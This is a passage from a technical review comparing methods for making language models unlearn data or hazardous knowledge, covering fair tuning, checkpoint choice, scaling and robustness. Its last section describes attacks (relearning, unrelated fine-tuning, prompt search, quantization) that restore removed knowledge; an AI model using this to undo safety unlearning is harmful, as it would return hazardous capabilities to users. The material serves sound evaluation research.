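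PINT's lead is largest on the poisons. It made them undetectable while keeping 91% of the model's utility, compared with 63% for the best competitor. The search was also fairest on this task, because every method got exactly nine runs, with a test every 25 training steps. On the other tasks, the researchers widened the range of each method's settings until the runs covered the whole trade-off, so the number of runs could differ between methods. An extra run can raise the area but never lower it, so methods with more runs have an advantage. The frontier also keeps the luckiest runs, and each task used only one random seed for the search.

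With a single run, the area is $F \times U$. On the Zephyr results, RMU scores 0.81 and ELM 0.79 if $U$ is based on MMLU above chance. If $U$ is instead the share of the original MMLU score, ELM leads by 0.86 to 0.82, the same reversal as with the harmonic mean. The area also gives every level of forgetting equal weight. A method that removes 60% of the target without reducing the model's utility scores 0.6, the same as one that removes all of it but loses 40% of the utility. Someone who needs to remove knowledge about biological weapons should look only at the end of the frontier near complete forgetting.

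To test PINT more directly, Shkabrii and colleagues taught a model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, then tried to remove only the occupations of 256 of them. PINT and RMU both brought accuracy on those occupations close to chance. Accuracy on the same people's majors stayed at 97% with PINT but fell from 99% to 19% with RMU, even after the researchers tuned RMU's layers and settings. RMU's single random target probably makes it hard to separate two facts about one person.

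PINT was also used to remove cybersecurity knowledge from Llama 3 70B. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 53.0% to 27.6%, while MMLU fell by only 0.2 points. The test did not compare PINT with another method. It also had no boundary questions, so it is unclear how much harmless security knowledge the model lost.

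## Tuning each method fairly and choosing its checkpoint

Changing one setting can reverse a comparison between two methods. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* compared RMU with KL Min (gradient ascent with a KL retain loss) on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that processes images, using the same learning rate for both. At $10^{-5}$, RMU was clearly better and KL Min seemed to have no effect. At $5\times10^{-5}$, KL Min was far better. A study that tested only one of these rates could have reported its result as a finding about the methods.

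Plotting a frontier over many runs avoids part of this problem, but most papers report one run per method. A lead of a few points is then weak evidence that a method is better, unless the researchers tuned every method with similar care. Giving each method the same number of runs helps, but the result also depends on the range of settings they search, the score they use to pick the best run and the data they compute that score on.

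### What each setting does

The usual optimizer, AdamW, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Doubling the whole loss therefore changes almost nothing, while doubling the learning rate roughly doubles how far the weights move per step. The model barely changes if the learning rate is too low, and loses far more than the knowledge it was meant to forget if the rate is too high.

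Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, measured this on Phi-3 Mini, which had to forget ten famous people from the RWKU benchmark. They tried five learning rates per method and published the best three. The scores below are ROUGE recall on questions about the ten people and on questions about related facts that the model should keep:

| Method | Learning rate | Target questions | Related questions |
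|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| GradDiff | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| GradDiff | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| DPO | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| DPO | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| SatImp | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| SatImp | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.07 | 0.53 |

SatImp is a version of GradDiff that weights some tokens more heavily than others. Slightly more than doubling GradDiff's learning rate removed almost no extra target knowledge but lowered the score on the related questions by another 0.10. The full spread is probably wider, since the two worst learning rates for each method are missing.

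The number of steps has a similar effect, because more steps also let the weights move further. In Ko and colleagues' experiment on harmful replies, 140 extra steps removed the last 4% of those replies and halved the quality of answers to adjacent questions.

The retain weight matters mainly relative to the forget weight, because AdamW largely cancels the overall scale of the loss. The effect of changing the retain weight can be erratic. In Wang and colleagues' TOFU runs, GradDiff produced much better forgetting with a retain weight of 2 than with 1 or 4.

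NPO's $\beta$ decides how soon the method stops pushing. The push on an answer starts at full strength and has halved when

$$\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = 3^{-1/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its original one. At $\beta=0.5$ this happens once the answer is 9 times less likely, at 0.1 once it is 59,000 times less likely, and at 0.05 only after a factor of 3.5 billion. For a 20-token answer whose tokens each started at a probability of 0.9, those points correspond to token probabilities of about 0.81, 0.52 and 0.30. A longer answer reaches the same point after a smaller change per token. The best $\beta$ therefore depends on how long the forget answers are, which is one reason to expect that it won't carry over between datasets.

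Researchers have to tune RMU's layer and steering strength $c$ (the size of the random target) together, because activations usually get longer in later layers. A strength that disrupts an early layer may do little to a late one. On TOFU, Wang and colleagues' RMU models could no longer recall any of the authors they were meant to keep, whereas Yüce and colleagues got an RMU model that lost only 1.3% of its score on retain questions.

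The training loss doesn't show when a setting is right, so the only way to judge a setting is to train with it and test the model. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the loss changes steadily in one direction while the test results first improve and then get worse.

### Good settings often fail elsewhere

Good settings may not even carry over between forget sets from the same benchmark. Yüce and colleagues tuned each method on TOFU's 20-author set, using Llama 3.2 1B, and then used the same settings on the smaller sets. Their main score is

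$$\text{unlearning quality} = \max(0,\; \text{forget gain} - \text{retain loss})$$

The forget gain is the percentage fall in a language-model judge's score on forget questions, taking the worst case across several attempts to get the answer. The retain loss is the percentage fall in the judge's score on retain questions.

| Method | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors (used for tuning) |
|---|---|---|---|
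| GradDiff | 0.3 | 8.4 | 24.8 |
| DPO | 72.2 | 34.2 | 31.6 |
| NPO | 40.7 | 36.9 | 54.6 |
| SimNPO | 33.7 | 30.1 | 33.9 |
| JensUn | 3.5 | 2.7 | 82.8 |
| SatImp | 31.1 | 36.3 | 60.7 |
| ATWU | 29.5 | 45.0 | 78.1 |

ATWU, Yüce and colleagues' own method, learns which tokens in the forget text carry the facts and concentrates unlearning on them. JensUn and ATWU lead on the set used for tuning, but DPO easily beats both on the smallest set. Part of the reason is that a smaller set means less training. Ten passes in batches of 32 give about 125 updates with 400 questions, but only about a dozen with 40. Yüce and colleagues also point out that ATWU has little to learn from when the forget set is small.

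JensUn's collapse needs another explanation, because with ten authors it forgot too much. It removed all the target answers but also lowered the retain score by 97%, compared with 15% on the 20-author set. These are single runs, so chance may have contributed.

The best settings change even more between benchmarks. GradDiff's chosen learning rate was 16 times lower on RWKU than on TOFU. For NPO, the chosen retain weight was 34 times the forget weight on TOFU, but on RWKU the forget weight was nearly 8 times the retain weight. DPO shifted in the opposite direction, with a forget weight 25 times the retain weight on TOFU and a retain weight 23 times the forget weight on RWKU. The base models also differ, and other combinations might have worked almost as well, so these ratios aren't precise optima, but they do show that copying settings from a TOFU paper to another benchmark is risky.

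Yang and colleagues similarly report that the best settings for one dataset and model don't carry over to others. For example, Qwen2.5 1.5B forgot more aggressively than Llama 3.2 1B with the same settings. They ran seven tuning runs per method on TOFU and six more on each new benchmark, even when they started from the best TOFU settings.

### Mixing weights to save training runs

To reduce that cost, Yang and colleagues build on the idea of mixing an unlearned model's weights with the original's, which three of them had helped develop for comparing methods at equal utility. Their EfficientSoup procedure trains only two models, normally with the same default settings and different random seeds. It mixes the better one with the original model and searches for the best proportion by repeatedly halving the range. It then mixes the result with the other unlearned model in the same way. At each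 step it keeps the mixture with the lowest deviation score:

$$100\sqrt{\mathrm{ES}_{\text{forget}}^2 + (1-\mathrm{ES}_{\text{retain}})^2}$$

ES stands for extraction strength, and a perfect model scores zero. On Llama 3.2 1B, computing ES takes about three seconds, while a training run takes 10 to 20 minutes.

Training two models instead of seven saved about 70% of the computing time on TOFU. For NPO on Llama 3.1 8B, the time fell from 8.4 GPU-hours to 2.5. The saving was about 60% on WMDP and MUSE, because each check there used the full set of tests. The mixed models also did slightly better than the best tuned ones. On WMDP, NPO's accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 28.6% to 27.4%, while its MMLU accuracy rose from 50.1% to 51.2%.

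Yang and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which the squared deviation score forms a bowl around the best weights. If two runs are equally far from the bottom and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, an equal mixture multiplies the excess error by

$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

It therefore halves when the errors are unrelated and stays the same when they are identical. Mixing with the original model instead helps by undoing part of the change in a run that went too far, much as a lower learning rate would have done.

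Under the same model, mixing fails when both runs forgot too little, because no mixture of them can forget enough. It also fails when a run badly damaged the language model, because mixing reduces the forgetting along with the damage, as happened to gradient ascent in Wang and colleagues' TOFU tests.

EfficientSoup is a cheap way to adjust how strongly a model has unlearned, but it doesn't settle which method is best. These are three of the methods on Llama 3.2 1B with TOFU's 20-author set:

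| Method | Overall score, best of 7 runs | Overall score, EfficientSoup | Reply quality, best of 7 runs | Reply quality, EfficientSoup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 6.1 | 7.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| NPO | 5.7 | 7.1 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| SimNPO | 6.9 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 6.1 |

Mixing moves GradDiff ahead of SimNPO on the overall score, although a language-model judge still rates GradDiff's replies only 1 out of 10. The overall score is the root mean square of a forgetting score and a retention score, each out of 10, which penalizes imbalance even less than an ordinary average. A model with perfect forgetting and no retention would get 7.1, compared with 5 under an ordinary average.

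### Unequal effort

Using one configuration for every method favours whichever method happens to work well at those settings. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* lists eight earlier benchmarks for models that process images. Five use a single configuration for all methods, two tune each method, and one doesn't list its settings. Tuning each method separately doesn't guarantee that the chosen run will forget the target. In the same paper's results for Qwen3-VL-8B, KL Min's chosen run left accuracy on multiple-choice image questions about the target at 88.8%, the same as before unlearning.

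A more common problem is that researchers tune their own method and run the others at default settings. RMU's results show how much tuning can matter. Yüce and colleagues note that earlier work found RMU weaker than several preference-based methods on TOFU. After they tuned every method, RMU scored 85.9 for unlearning quality on Llama 3.1 8B, against 62.8 for SimNPO and 43.0 for NPO. They say that earlier comparisons tuned the loss weights but not the learning rate or, for RMU, the layer and steering strength.

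Dorna and colleagues made a serious effort to be fair in their TOFU ranking. They state that every method got 27 tuning trials. However, the grids in the nine-method version of their paper don't all multiply out to 27:

| Method | Settings in the grid | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, IdkNLL | 5 learning rates × 4 retain weights | 20 |
| SimNPO | 3 learning rates × 2 × 2 × 2 values of other settings | 24 |
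| NPO, IdkDPO, AltPO, UNDIAL | 3 learning rates × 3 retain weights × 3 values of β | 27 |
| RMU | 3 learning rates × 3 steering strengths × 3 layers | 27 |

(For SimNPO, the paper lists $\delta$ twice with different values. One of them is probably a misprint for another setting, such as the weight on the forget loss.)

The missing runs probably made little difference. If all the settings were equally good and the scores varied only by chance, the best of 20 runs would be about 1.87 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 27 about 2.00. SimNPO also came first despite having fewer combinations than most of its rivals.

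The ranges are a bigger concern, especially for RMU. Its grid doesn't include the retain weight or any layer below 6. Yüce and colleagues searched more widely on the same 1B model and forget set, and chose layer 4 with a steering strength of 4.4, which falls between the grid's values of 1 and 10. The narrow grid may help explain why Dorna and colleagues' RMU model lost so much utility.

Even Yüce and colleagues may not have found RMU's best settings. They chose layer 4, the lowest they allowed, and a learning rate of $4.9\times10^{-5}$, just below their limit of $5\times10^{-5}$. When they adjusted the learning rate for the 8B model, it was again close to the limit. A best setting at the edge of the range usually means the search should have gone further.

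The researchers' own method, ATWU, also had advantages that the number of trials doesn't show. Each search began from the settings in the method's original paper, which for ATWU came from the researchers' own development work. Their listed settings for ATWU on TOFU are round numbers, such as 0.50, 3.00 and 7.00, while the other methods have values like 0.79 and 2.14, which suggests that they chose some of ATWU's settings by hand. ATWU's 5.8-point lead over RMU comes from single runs, so it is too small to show that ATWU is better.

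### Tuning on a cheap substitute score

A full evaluation is often too expensive to repeat for every setting. Yüce and colleagues paid about $180 in language-model judge fees for one round of final evaluation, so they tuned in two stages and used the judge only on the final models. On TOFU, they first gave each method 50 trials on the 1B model, with an optimizer that used earlier results to choose the next settings. They picked the trial with the largest gap between extraction strength on the retain set and on the forget set. They then kept that trial's settings and adjusted only the learning rate in five more trials on the 8B model. On RWKU, they first ran 20 short trials at a fixed learning rate, then tuned the learning rate over full-length runs.

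This makes a broad search affordable, but the substitute score can reward the wrong run. These are results for the 1B model on the 20-author set:

| Method | Substitute score | Unlearning quality from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| ATWU | 0.717 | 78.1 |
| FUNDIAL | 0.712 | 35.4 |
| SatImp | 0.704 | 60.7 |
| NPO | 0.627 | 54.6 |
| GradDiff | 0.550 | 24.8 |
| JensUn | 0.537 | 82.8 |

FUNDIAL, a version of UNDIAL that acts only on nouns, scores nearly the same as ATWU on the substitute metric. But the judge, which also counts paraphrased answers, gives it less than half of ATWU's score.

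For tuning, the substitute only has to rank runs of the same method correctly, and comparing different methods can't test that. Sending the best three or four runs of each method to the judge would be a better check, and would still require far fewer judgments than scoring every trial.

The substitute also doesn't measure whether the model can still write fluently. On the 8B model, JensUn scored 88.3 for unlearning quality, slightly above RMU, but its win rate against the original model on everyday instructions was only 11%, compared with 48% in the original JensUn paper's tests on history facts. This result is weak evidence against JensUn itself, because a search that also measured fluency might have picked a much better run.

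Yüce and colleagues overruled the search once, on RWKU, when they rejected SatImp's best trial because it had forgotten too little, with a score of 0.13 on the target questions. Yet they accepted trials for SimNPO, NPO and DPO with higher scores of 0.22, 0.24 and 0.50. Requiring a minimum level of forgetting is sensible, but the same minimum has to apply to every method.

### Selecting the checkpoint

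Every additional run or checkpoint is another chance to get a lucky result. Yang and colleagues treat the random seed as a setting to tune, choosing from four values. On MUSE, they also save the model after each of ten epochs and select one of these checkpoints to report. With six tuning runs, the reported result may be the best of as many as 60 models.

Choosing the best seed can hide serious damage. In Ko and colleagues' test with three seeds, the average adjacent grade was 5.2, with a standard deviation of about 2. If scores are normally distributed, the best of four seeds would be about one standard deviation above the average, or about 7.3, which matches the grade before unlearning.

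Small gaps between settings may also be luck. In Yüce and colleagues' RWKU runs, one GradDiff variant had a substitute score of 0.454 at a learning rate of $1.54\times10^{-6}$ and 0.438 at $1.57\times10^{-6}$. A 2% change in the learning rate shouldn't matter, so the difference of 0.016 is probably noise. The scores for SimNPO's two best learning rates differed by only 0.002.

A retrained reference model makes it easier to choose a checkpoint, but a developer with a real deletion request doesn't have one. Lee and colleagues' stopping rule for MUSE depended on the retrained model's retain score, so nobody could apply it outside a benchmark. Dorna and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving privacy out of tuning, but their selection then favored models that forgot too much, which lowered those models' scores in the final ranking.

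A developer who fine-tunes a model on customer records could hold out a few similar records from training. The model's scores on those records would show roughly how it treats data it has never seen, so the developer could stop unlearning when the scores on the forget records reach the same level. Dorna and colleagues consider such matched sets impractical in most real cases, but developers who plan ahead can create them.

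### Is it legitimate to tune on the forget set?

Machine learning researchers normally keep test data out of tuning because a model has to work on examples it hasn't seen. Dorna and colleagues argue that unlearning on TOFU and MUSE is different because the developer knows exactly which data the model must forget. They see checking the model on that data and adjusting the settings before release as part of doing the job thoroughly.

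*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* argues that a model may learn to fail only on the examples used in unlearning. In one of its experiments, accuracy on the forget examples used in training was well below accuracy on new examples of the same things. On the retain set, accuracy was higher on the training examples than on new ones. Testing on the training examples therefore made unlearning look more successful than it was on both sets. The gap was much larger for questions with images than for text alone, since a landmark can look different in every photo. The paper accepts that testing on the training examples may be adequate when the target is an exact string, such as a credit card number.

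Both arguments are right for different purposes. A company that must delete one customer's records should tune on those records, but also test reworded questions, as Dorna and colleagues do. A developer removing knowledge about biological weapons has only a sample of what the model must forget, so it needs separate questions to test whether forgetting extends beyond that sample.

Unlike carrying out a deletion, comparing methods requires estimating how each will do on readers' own data. The best of 27 runs on one forget set gives too optimistic an estimate, even if every run was legitimate. With TOFU, researchers could easily run a fairer test by tuning on one group of 20 authors and then unlearning a different 20 with the same settings.

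### A fair protocol

A comparison that follows these steps would avoid most of the problems above:

1. Give each method the same number of runs, including the new one, and widen the range if the best setting is at its edge. Report computing time as well, because an NPO run takes about twice as long as a GradDiff run on Llama 3.2 1B.
2. Keep the data for choosing settings apart from the data for the final results. On TOFU this means different authors, and on WMDP it means different questions.
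3. Before the search, state the score that will pick the best run and any minimum level of forgetting or utility. Include every quality that the final ranking counts, as far as a developer could measure it, and fluency in particular. If a cheap substitute does the first selection, run the full test on several of the best runs.
4. Train the chosen configuration again with at least five new seeds, and report the average and the spread.

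This is practical for a small model. Based on Yang and colleagues' timings, 27 tuning runs and five repeats on TOFU's largest forget set would take about 11 GPU-hours for NPO and 6 for GradDiff. Researchers may have to do fewer runs for larger models, but they can still give each method the same number and report it.

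## Checking whether a ranking holds on other models

Most researchers compare unlearning methods on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, because larger models cost too much to train dozens of times. Someone with a 32B or 70B model has to guess whether the method that ranks best on a small model will also rank best on theirs.

Within the Llama family, the best and worst methods mostly keep their ranks between 1B and 8B parameters, but the order in the middle changes. Switching to another family at about the same size can change the ranking more, and a method that has no effect on one family can be among the most thorough on another.

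None of the main comparisons changes only the model's size. Yüce and colleagues used only Llama models but reused most of the settings they had found at the 1B size. Ataee and Triantafillou ran twelve methods on four models but list only one group of settings per method. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) tuned each method separately at each size, but its two models come from different generations of the OLMo family.

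| Comparison | Sizes | Model family | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yüce and colleagues | 1B, 8B | Llama 3.2 and 3.1 | From 1B, with a new learning rate at 8B |
| Ataee and Triantafillou | 3B, 8B | Llama 3.2 and 3.1 | Same for both |
| Ataee and Triantafillou | 7B, 8B | Zephyr and Llama | Same for both |
| Ataee and Triantafillou | 8B, 32B | Llama and Qwen | Same for both, but Qwen in 4 bits |
| Boglioni and colleagues | 1B, 7B | OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 | Tuned separately |

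### Different sizes of Llama

These are unlearning quality scores (forget gain minus retain loss) for eight of the methods that Yüce and colleagues tested on TOFU's 20-author set. WGA is a version of GradDiff that gives less weight to tokens that already have low probability under the model.

| Method | 1B score | 1B rank | 8B score | 8B rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JensUn | 82.8 | 1 | 88.3 | 2 |
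| ATWU | 78.1 | 2 | 91.7 | 1 |
| SatImp | 60.7 | 3 | 75.6 | 3 |
| NPO | 54.6 | 4 | 43.0 | 7 |
| WGA | 41.5 | 5 | 62.1 | 5 |
| SimNPO | 33.9 | 6 | 62.8 | 4 |
| DPO | 31.6 | 7 | 44.5 | 6 |
| GradDiff | 24.8 | 8 | 22.4 | 8 |

The top three methods and the bottom one are the same at both sizes, but NPO beats SimNPO by 21 points at 1B and loses to it by 20 at 8B. Model size may not be the cause of this reversal, because the loss weights and $\beta$ carried over from 1B may suit NPO badly at 8B, and each score comes from a single run.

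On the 8B model, MMLU scores hardly changed. Of the eight methods, DPO lost the most, at 2.3 points. JensUn ranked second at 8B, but it seriously damaged the model. Replies became much more repetitive (the repetition score fell from 546 to 236), which is consistent with JensUn's win rate of only 11%. ATWU, SatImp and WGA all forgot more at 8B than at 1B and lost less of their retain scores.

Ataee and Triantafillou provide a second Llama comparison, on WMDP. Each cell below gives percent accuracy on the hazardous biology questions, then on MMLU. Adaptive-RMU scales RMU's random target to the size of the model's activations, and RSV is another method that steers activations.

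| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Zephyr-7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 62 / 55 | 70 / 66 | 65 / 60 | 82 / 81 |
| RMU | 37 / 55 | 33 / 64 | 27 / 51 | 83 / 82 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26 / 49 | 27 / 60 | 64 / 60 | 75 / 82 |
| RSV | 63 / 55 | 71 / 66 | 28 / 57 | 83 / 82 |
| NPO | 40 / 51 | 53 / 63 | 46 / 58 | 83 / 82 |
| SimNPO | 40 / 52 | 50 / 61 | 47 / 58 | 83 / 82 |
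| DPO | 58 / 55 | 64 / 65 | 45 / 58 | 83 / 82 |
| GradDiff | 27 / 39 | 25 / 24 | 25 / 26 | 83 / 82 |

The methods rank in nearly the same order on the two Llama models, but the gaps between them differ. RMU and NPO cause about the same amount of forgetting at 3B, while at 8B RMU removes 82% of the above-chance biology accuracy and NPO only 38%. GradDiff causes almost complete forgetting at both sizes, but it lowers MMLU by 16 points at 3B and by 42 at 8B.

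### Different families at the same size

Some methods have opposite results on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, even though the models are close in size. Adaptive-RMU lowers Llama's biology accuracy almost to chance but leaves Zephyr's unchanged, while RSV does the opposite. DPO removes 13% of Llama's above-chance biology accuracy and 51% of Zephyr's.

A likely reason is that the settings suit one model but not the other. Every RMU run used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, a retain weight of 1,200 and a steering strength of 6.5. Activations differ in size from model to model, so a random target of fixed size can disturb one model much more than another.

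Earlier results support this explanation. RMU lowers Zephyr's MMLU score by nine points here and Llama's by only two, but in Diamant and colleagues' WMDP++ tests it damaged Llama far more than Zephyr. If one family were simply more fragile, it should have been damaged more in both studies.

Ataee and Triantafillou also classify each run by how much it changes the weights' sensitivity to target, adjacent and general text. A run is a "no-op" if sensitivity changes by less than 1.5% for all three. It is "partially localized" if sensitivity changes more for target text than for adjacent text, and "collateral dominant" if the reverse is true. It is "globally destructive" if sensitivity changes nearly as much for general text as for the other two.

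RMU gets three different labels on the four models:

| Model | Change on target texts | Change on adjacent texts | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.9% | 4.1% | Partially localized |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1% | 6.0% | Partially localized |
| Zephyr-7B | 22.1% | 22.6% | Collateral dominant |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.1% | 0.0% | No-op |

The difference between Llama and Zephyr is less clear than their two labels make it look. Zephyr's half-point gap is within the margin of error, and the margins for both Llama models overlap too. The models differ more in the overall size of the change, which is about three times as large on Zephyr as on Llama-3.1-8B and almost zero on Qwen.

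Accuracy on adjacent subjects is also uncertain, because the researchers sampled only 40 questions per set. On such a sample, RMU's relative drop on Llama-3.1-8B's adjacent subjects was 28%. When the researchers asked that model all 410 questions, RMU's drop was about 19%, while NPO's was still 16%. The last two figures use the ATU model as the baseline, since ATU changed almost nothing. RMU removed much more of the target than NPO did, so it was probably the more selective of the two on this model.

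### What happened at 32B

Ten of the twelve methods left Qwen3-32B's biology accuracy at about 83%, above the original model's 81.5%. (The count in the paper's text is eleven, but Adaptive-RMU and SPUL both have lower scores in its table.) Even ATU scored 83%, so the small rise probably comes from how the researchers ran the test. The prompt-based method SPUL reduced both the biology and MMLU scores to chance.

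After unlearning, the 32B Qwen model could no longer predict the hazardous biology papers, but it still answered the biology questions. NPO raised its perplexity on the papers by a factor of $10^{40}$, compared with $10^{31}$ on Llama-3.1-8B, and gradient ascent raised perplexity by a factor of about $10^{70}$ on both models. On Llama, these increases came with lower accuracy on the questions.

The experiment can't show whether size caused this, because Qwen3-32B also comes from a different family and was the only model the researchers loaded in 4-bit precision to fit their hardware. The settings may also have been too weak for it. Adaptive-RMU, which scales its target to the model's activations, lowered biology accuracy to 75%, while RMU had no effect.

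Other results suggest that unlearning can work on larger models. Shkabrii and colleagues' PINT lowered Llama 3 70B's accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions to near chance. In Fan and colleagues' tests, NPO and RMU each removed much of Qwen2.5-14B's hazardous knowledge.

### Tuning separately at 1B and 7B

Boglioni and colleagues built LACUNA to test whether unlearning changes the weights that store a fact. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and gave each group a random 5% of the model's eligible weights, with no overlap. During further pretraining, text about a group could update only that group's weights. The researchers therefore know where each person's email address, phone number, birth city and driver's license number are stored.

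They then unlearned one type of detail for 100 people at a time. AlphaEdit edits selected layers in a direction meant to leave other facts unchanged. MemFlex updates only the parts of the model where the forget and retain gradients differ. OracleGrad is GradDiff restricted to the weights that hold the target, which gives it an unfair advantage.

The results for email addresses were:

| Method | Exact memorization, 1B | Exact memorization, 7B | MMLU change, 1B | MMLU change, 7B |
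|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 37.1% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 1.6% | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 9.8% | −1.8 | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 1.6% | −1.2 | −1.5 |

Of the methods other than OracleGrad, SimNPO causes the most forgetting at 1B, but at 7B MemFlex causes more and lowers MMLU scores far less. The change in forgetting depends on the type of detail. With phone numbers, the two methods cause equal forgetting at 1B, and SimNPO causes more at 7B. SimNPO's loss on MMLU is more consistent across the four types of detail, ranging from 1 to 3 points at 1B and from 25 to 31 points at 7B.

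Part of the reason SimNPO looks worse on the larger model may be the test. A 1B model that starts close to the 25% expected from guessing has few points to lose on MMLU. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, SimNPO loses an average of 17 points at both sizes. But ARC-Easy is a rough check, because every reported change is a multiple of two points, which suggests a test of only 50 questions.

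Tuning each model size separately didn't prevent the damage either. The search gave SimNPO a retain weight 50 times higher at 7B than at 1B, but the tuning data contained only details about invented people. Settings chosen on such data can protect details about the other invented people while the model loses much of its general knowledge.

MemFlex also retains less than its accuracy suggests. After a 7B model unlearns email addresses with MemFlex, its top guess is right for every token of the details it should keep. But the probability it gives the full answer is close to zero, so a chatbot that samples its replies would rarely give that answer.

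One finding did hold at both sizes: the three ordinary methods scored near chance when Boglioni and colleagues measured how well the changes made by unlearning single out the weights that store the target. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SimNPO scored 0.515 at 1B and 0.512 at 7B, and the other two ordinary methods scored 0.500. OracleGrad scored about 0.91.

### Why size might matter

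In LACUNA, both SimNPO and AlphaEdit left less of all four types of detail about the invented people in the 7B model than in the 1B model. The tests used only details that each model had memorized. Larger models memorize more, which could make forgetting harder, and the 7B model did learn more of the details, but this didn't make them harder to suppress. Boglioni and colleagues also recovered less from the unlearned 7B models, though they caution that their simple attack may just work less well at that size.

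A larger model might also store the same fact in more places. LACUNA's construction offers weak evidence for this. The 1B model memorized the details when it could use 5% of its eligible weights, but the 7B model failed to do so with 2%, even though that was more than twice as many weights. The two models also differ in generation and training, which could explain the result. Storage in more places could also explain why Qwen3-32B could answer questions about texts it could no longer predict, but the unlearning settings may simply have been too weak.

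The learning rate can also have a different effect in a larger model. One output of a layer is a sum over $n$ inputs, $y=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$. With AdamW, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ per step. If all the weights move in the direction that changes $y$ most, then

$$|\Delta y| \approx \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i|$$

This sum grows with $n$, and larger models usually have wider layers, so the same learning rate can change their outputs more. GradDiff damaged Llama more at 8B than at 3B, which fits this explanation. LACUNA's tuned learning rates also fit, since the rate at 7B was a third as large for MemFlex and half as large for OracleGrad, though SimNPO's stayed the same. The Qwen result goes the other way, so width can't be the whole explanation.

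### Choosing a method for a large model

Older comparisons cover even smaller models. Garg and colleagues tested removing passages of pretraining data from GPT-Neo at three sizes: 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They report that their bounded version of GradDiff had the lowest extraction score at every size. At 1.3B, it reduced the score from 67.6 to 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the next best method. They again took the other methods' results from earlier papers, and a lead on models up to 2.7B is weak evidence about how the methods would rank on a current model.

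Most of the studies discussed so far test models no larger than 8B parameters. Ataee and Triantafillou's Qwen runs compare many methods on larger models, but they used the same settings as for the smaller ones. Fan and colleagues' 14B results cover two methods, NPO and RMU, and PINT's 70B test did not compare it with any other method. These results are not enough to name a best method for a 32B or 70B model.

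A developer with such a model can still use rankings from small models, preferably in the same family, to shortlist methods. GradDiff, for example, came last at both sizes on TOFU and badly damaged three of the four models on WMDP. The developer should then tune two or three candidates on the large model, starting with the learning rate and, for RMU, the steering strength and layer. The score for choosing a run should include general ability as well as performance on the forget and retain sets, because LACUNA's 7B results show how much a model can lose outside those sets.

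## Testing whether forgetting survives attack

A model can pass every forgetting test before release and still reveal what it was meant to forget once someone retrains it, compresses it or finds the right prompt. No study has yet shown that an unlearning method reliably keeps knowledge out of a model whose weights are public. The ranking of methods depends on the attack, and some models resist attacks only because unlearning left them unable to function properly.

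Researchers use four main kinds of test:

| Test | What the tester does | Who could do the same after release |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning | Trains the model on some of the target material | Anyone with the weights and some of the material |
| Unrelated fine-tuning | Trains the model on an ordinary task | Any customer, even by accident |
| Adversarial prompts | Rewords the question, or has a computer search for text that brings out the answer | Any user for rewording; usually only someone with the weights for the search |
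| Quantization | Stores the weights in fewer bits | Anyone who runs the model on cheaper hardware |

Che and colleagues compared unlearning methods under many kinds of weight change in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). Fan and colleagues point out that this comparison used only multiple-choice accuracy, whereas their own comparison also scored written answers.

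### Related and unrelated training data

For relearning, Fan and colleagues trained each unlearned model on 400 texts from the biology forget set. For unrelated fine-tuning, they used 8,000 examples from one of three tasks: school maths (GSM8K), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and judging sentiment (SST-2). Relearning generally brought back more knowledge, though it used a twentieth as many examples.

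GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO generally held up better against relearning than RMU, RR, ELM and DPO did. With unrelated data, the order could reverse. The clearest figures come from Qwen2.5-14B, where the researchers tested only NPO and RMU. These are accuracies on the hazardous biology questions:

| Qwen2.5-14B | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 36% | 32% |
| After training on forget texts | 69% | 79% |
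| After training on GSM8K | 60% | 32% |
| After training on MNLI | 70% | 35% |
| After training on SST-2 | 53% | 36% |

Fine-tuning the NPO model on sentence pairs with no biology in them restored as much accuracy as fine-tuning it on the forget texts, while the RMU model's accuracy hardly changed. A customer who fine-tunes the NPO model for an innocent purpose could therefore undo the unlearning without noticing.

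A likely reason is that NPO had mostly suppressed the model's ability to give answers, as it did on Llama. Any training that teaches the model to answer normally again could reverse that, and the biology knowledge would still be in the model.

Some methods are designed to withstand retraining. NPO+SAM searches for weights where small changes don't undo the forgetting, and TAR simulates relearning attacks during unlearning. In Fan and colleagues' tests, NPO+SAM, TAR and NPO+IRM all improved resistance to both kinds of training. But NPO+IRM had already used GSM8K, one of the three "unrelated" tasks, during unlearning. RMU+LAT showed no consistent gain over RMU.

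The benefit of NPO+SAM may not carry over to other data. When Singh and colleagues tested it on facts about niche historical topics, 15% of the facts remained after unlearning, and retraining raised that to 58%. They say they tried a small range of settings and couldn't make the method work on this dataset.

### What happens when the attacker tunes too

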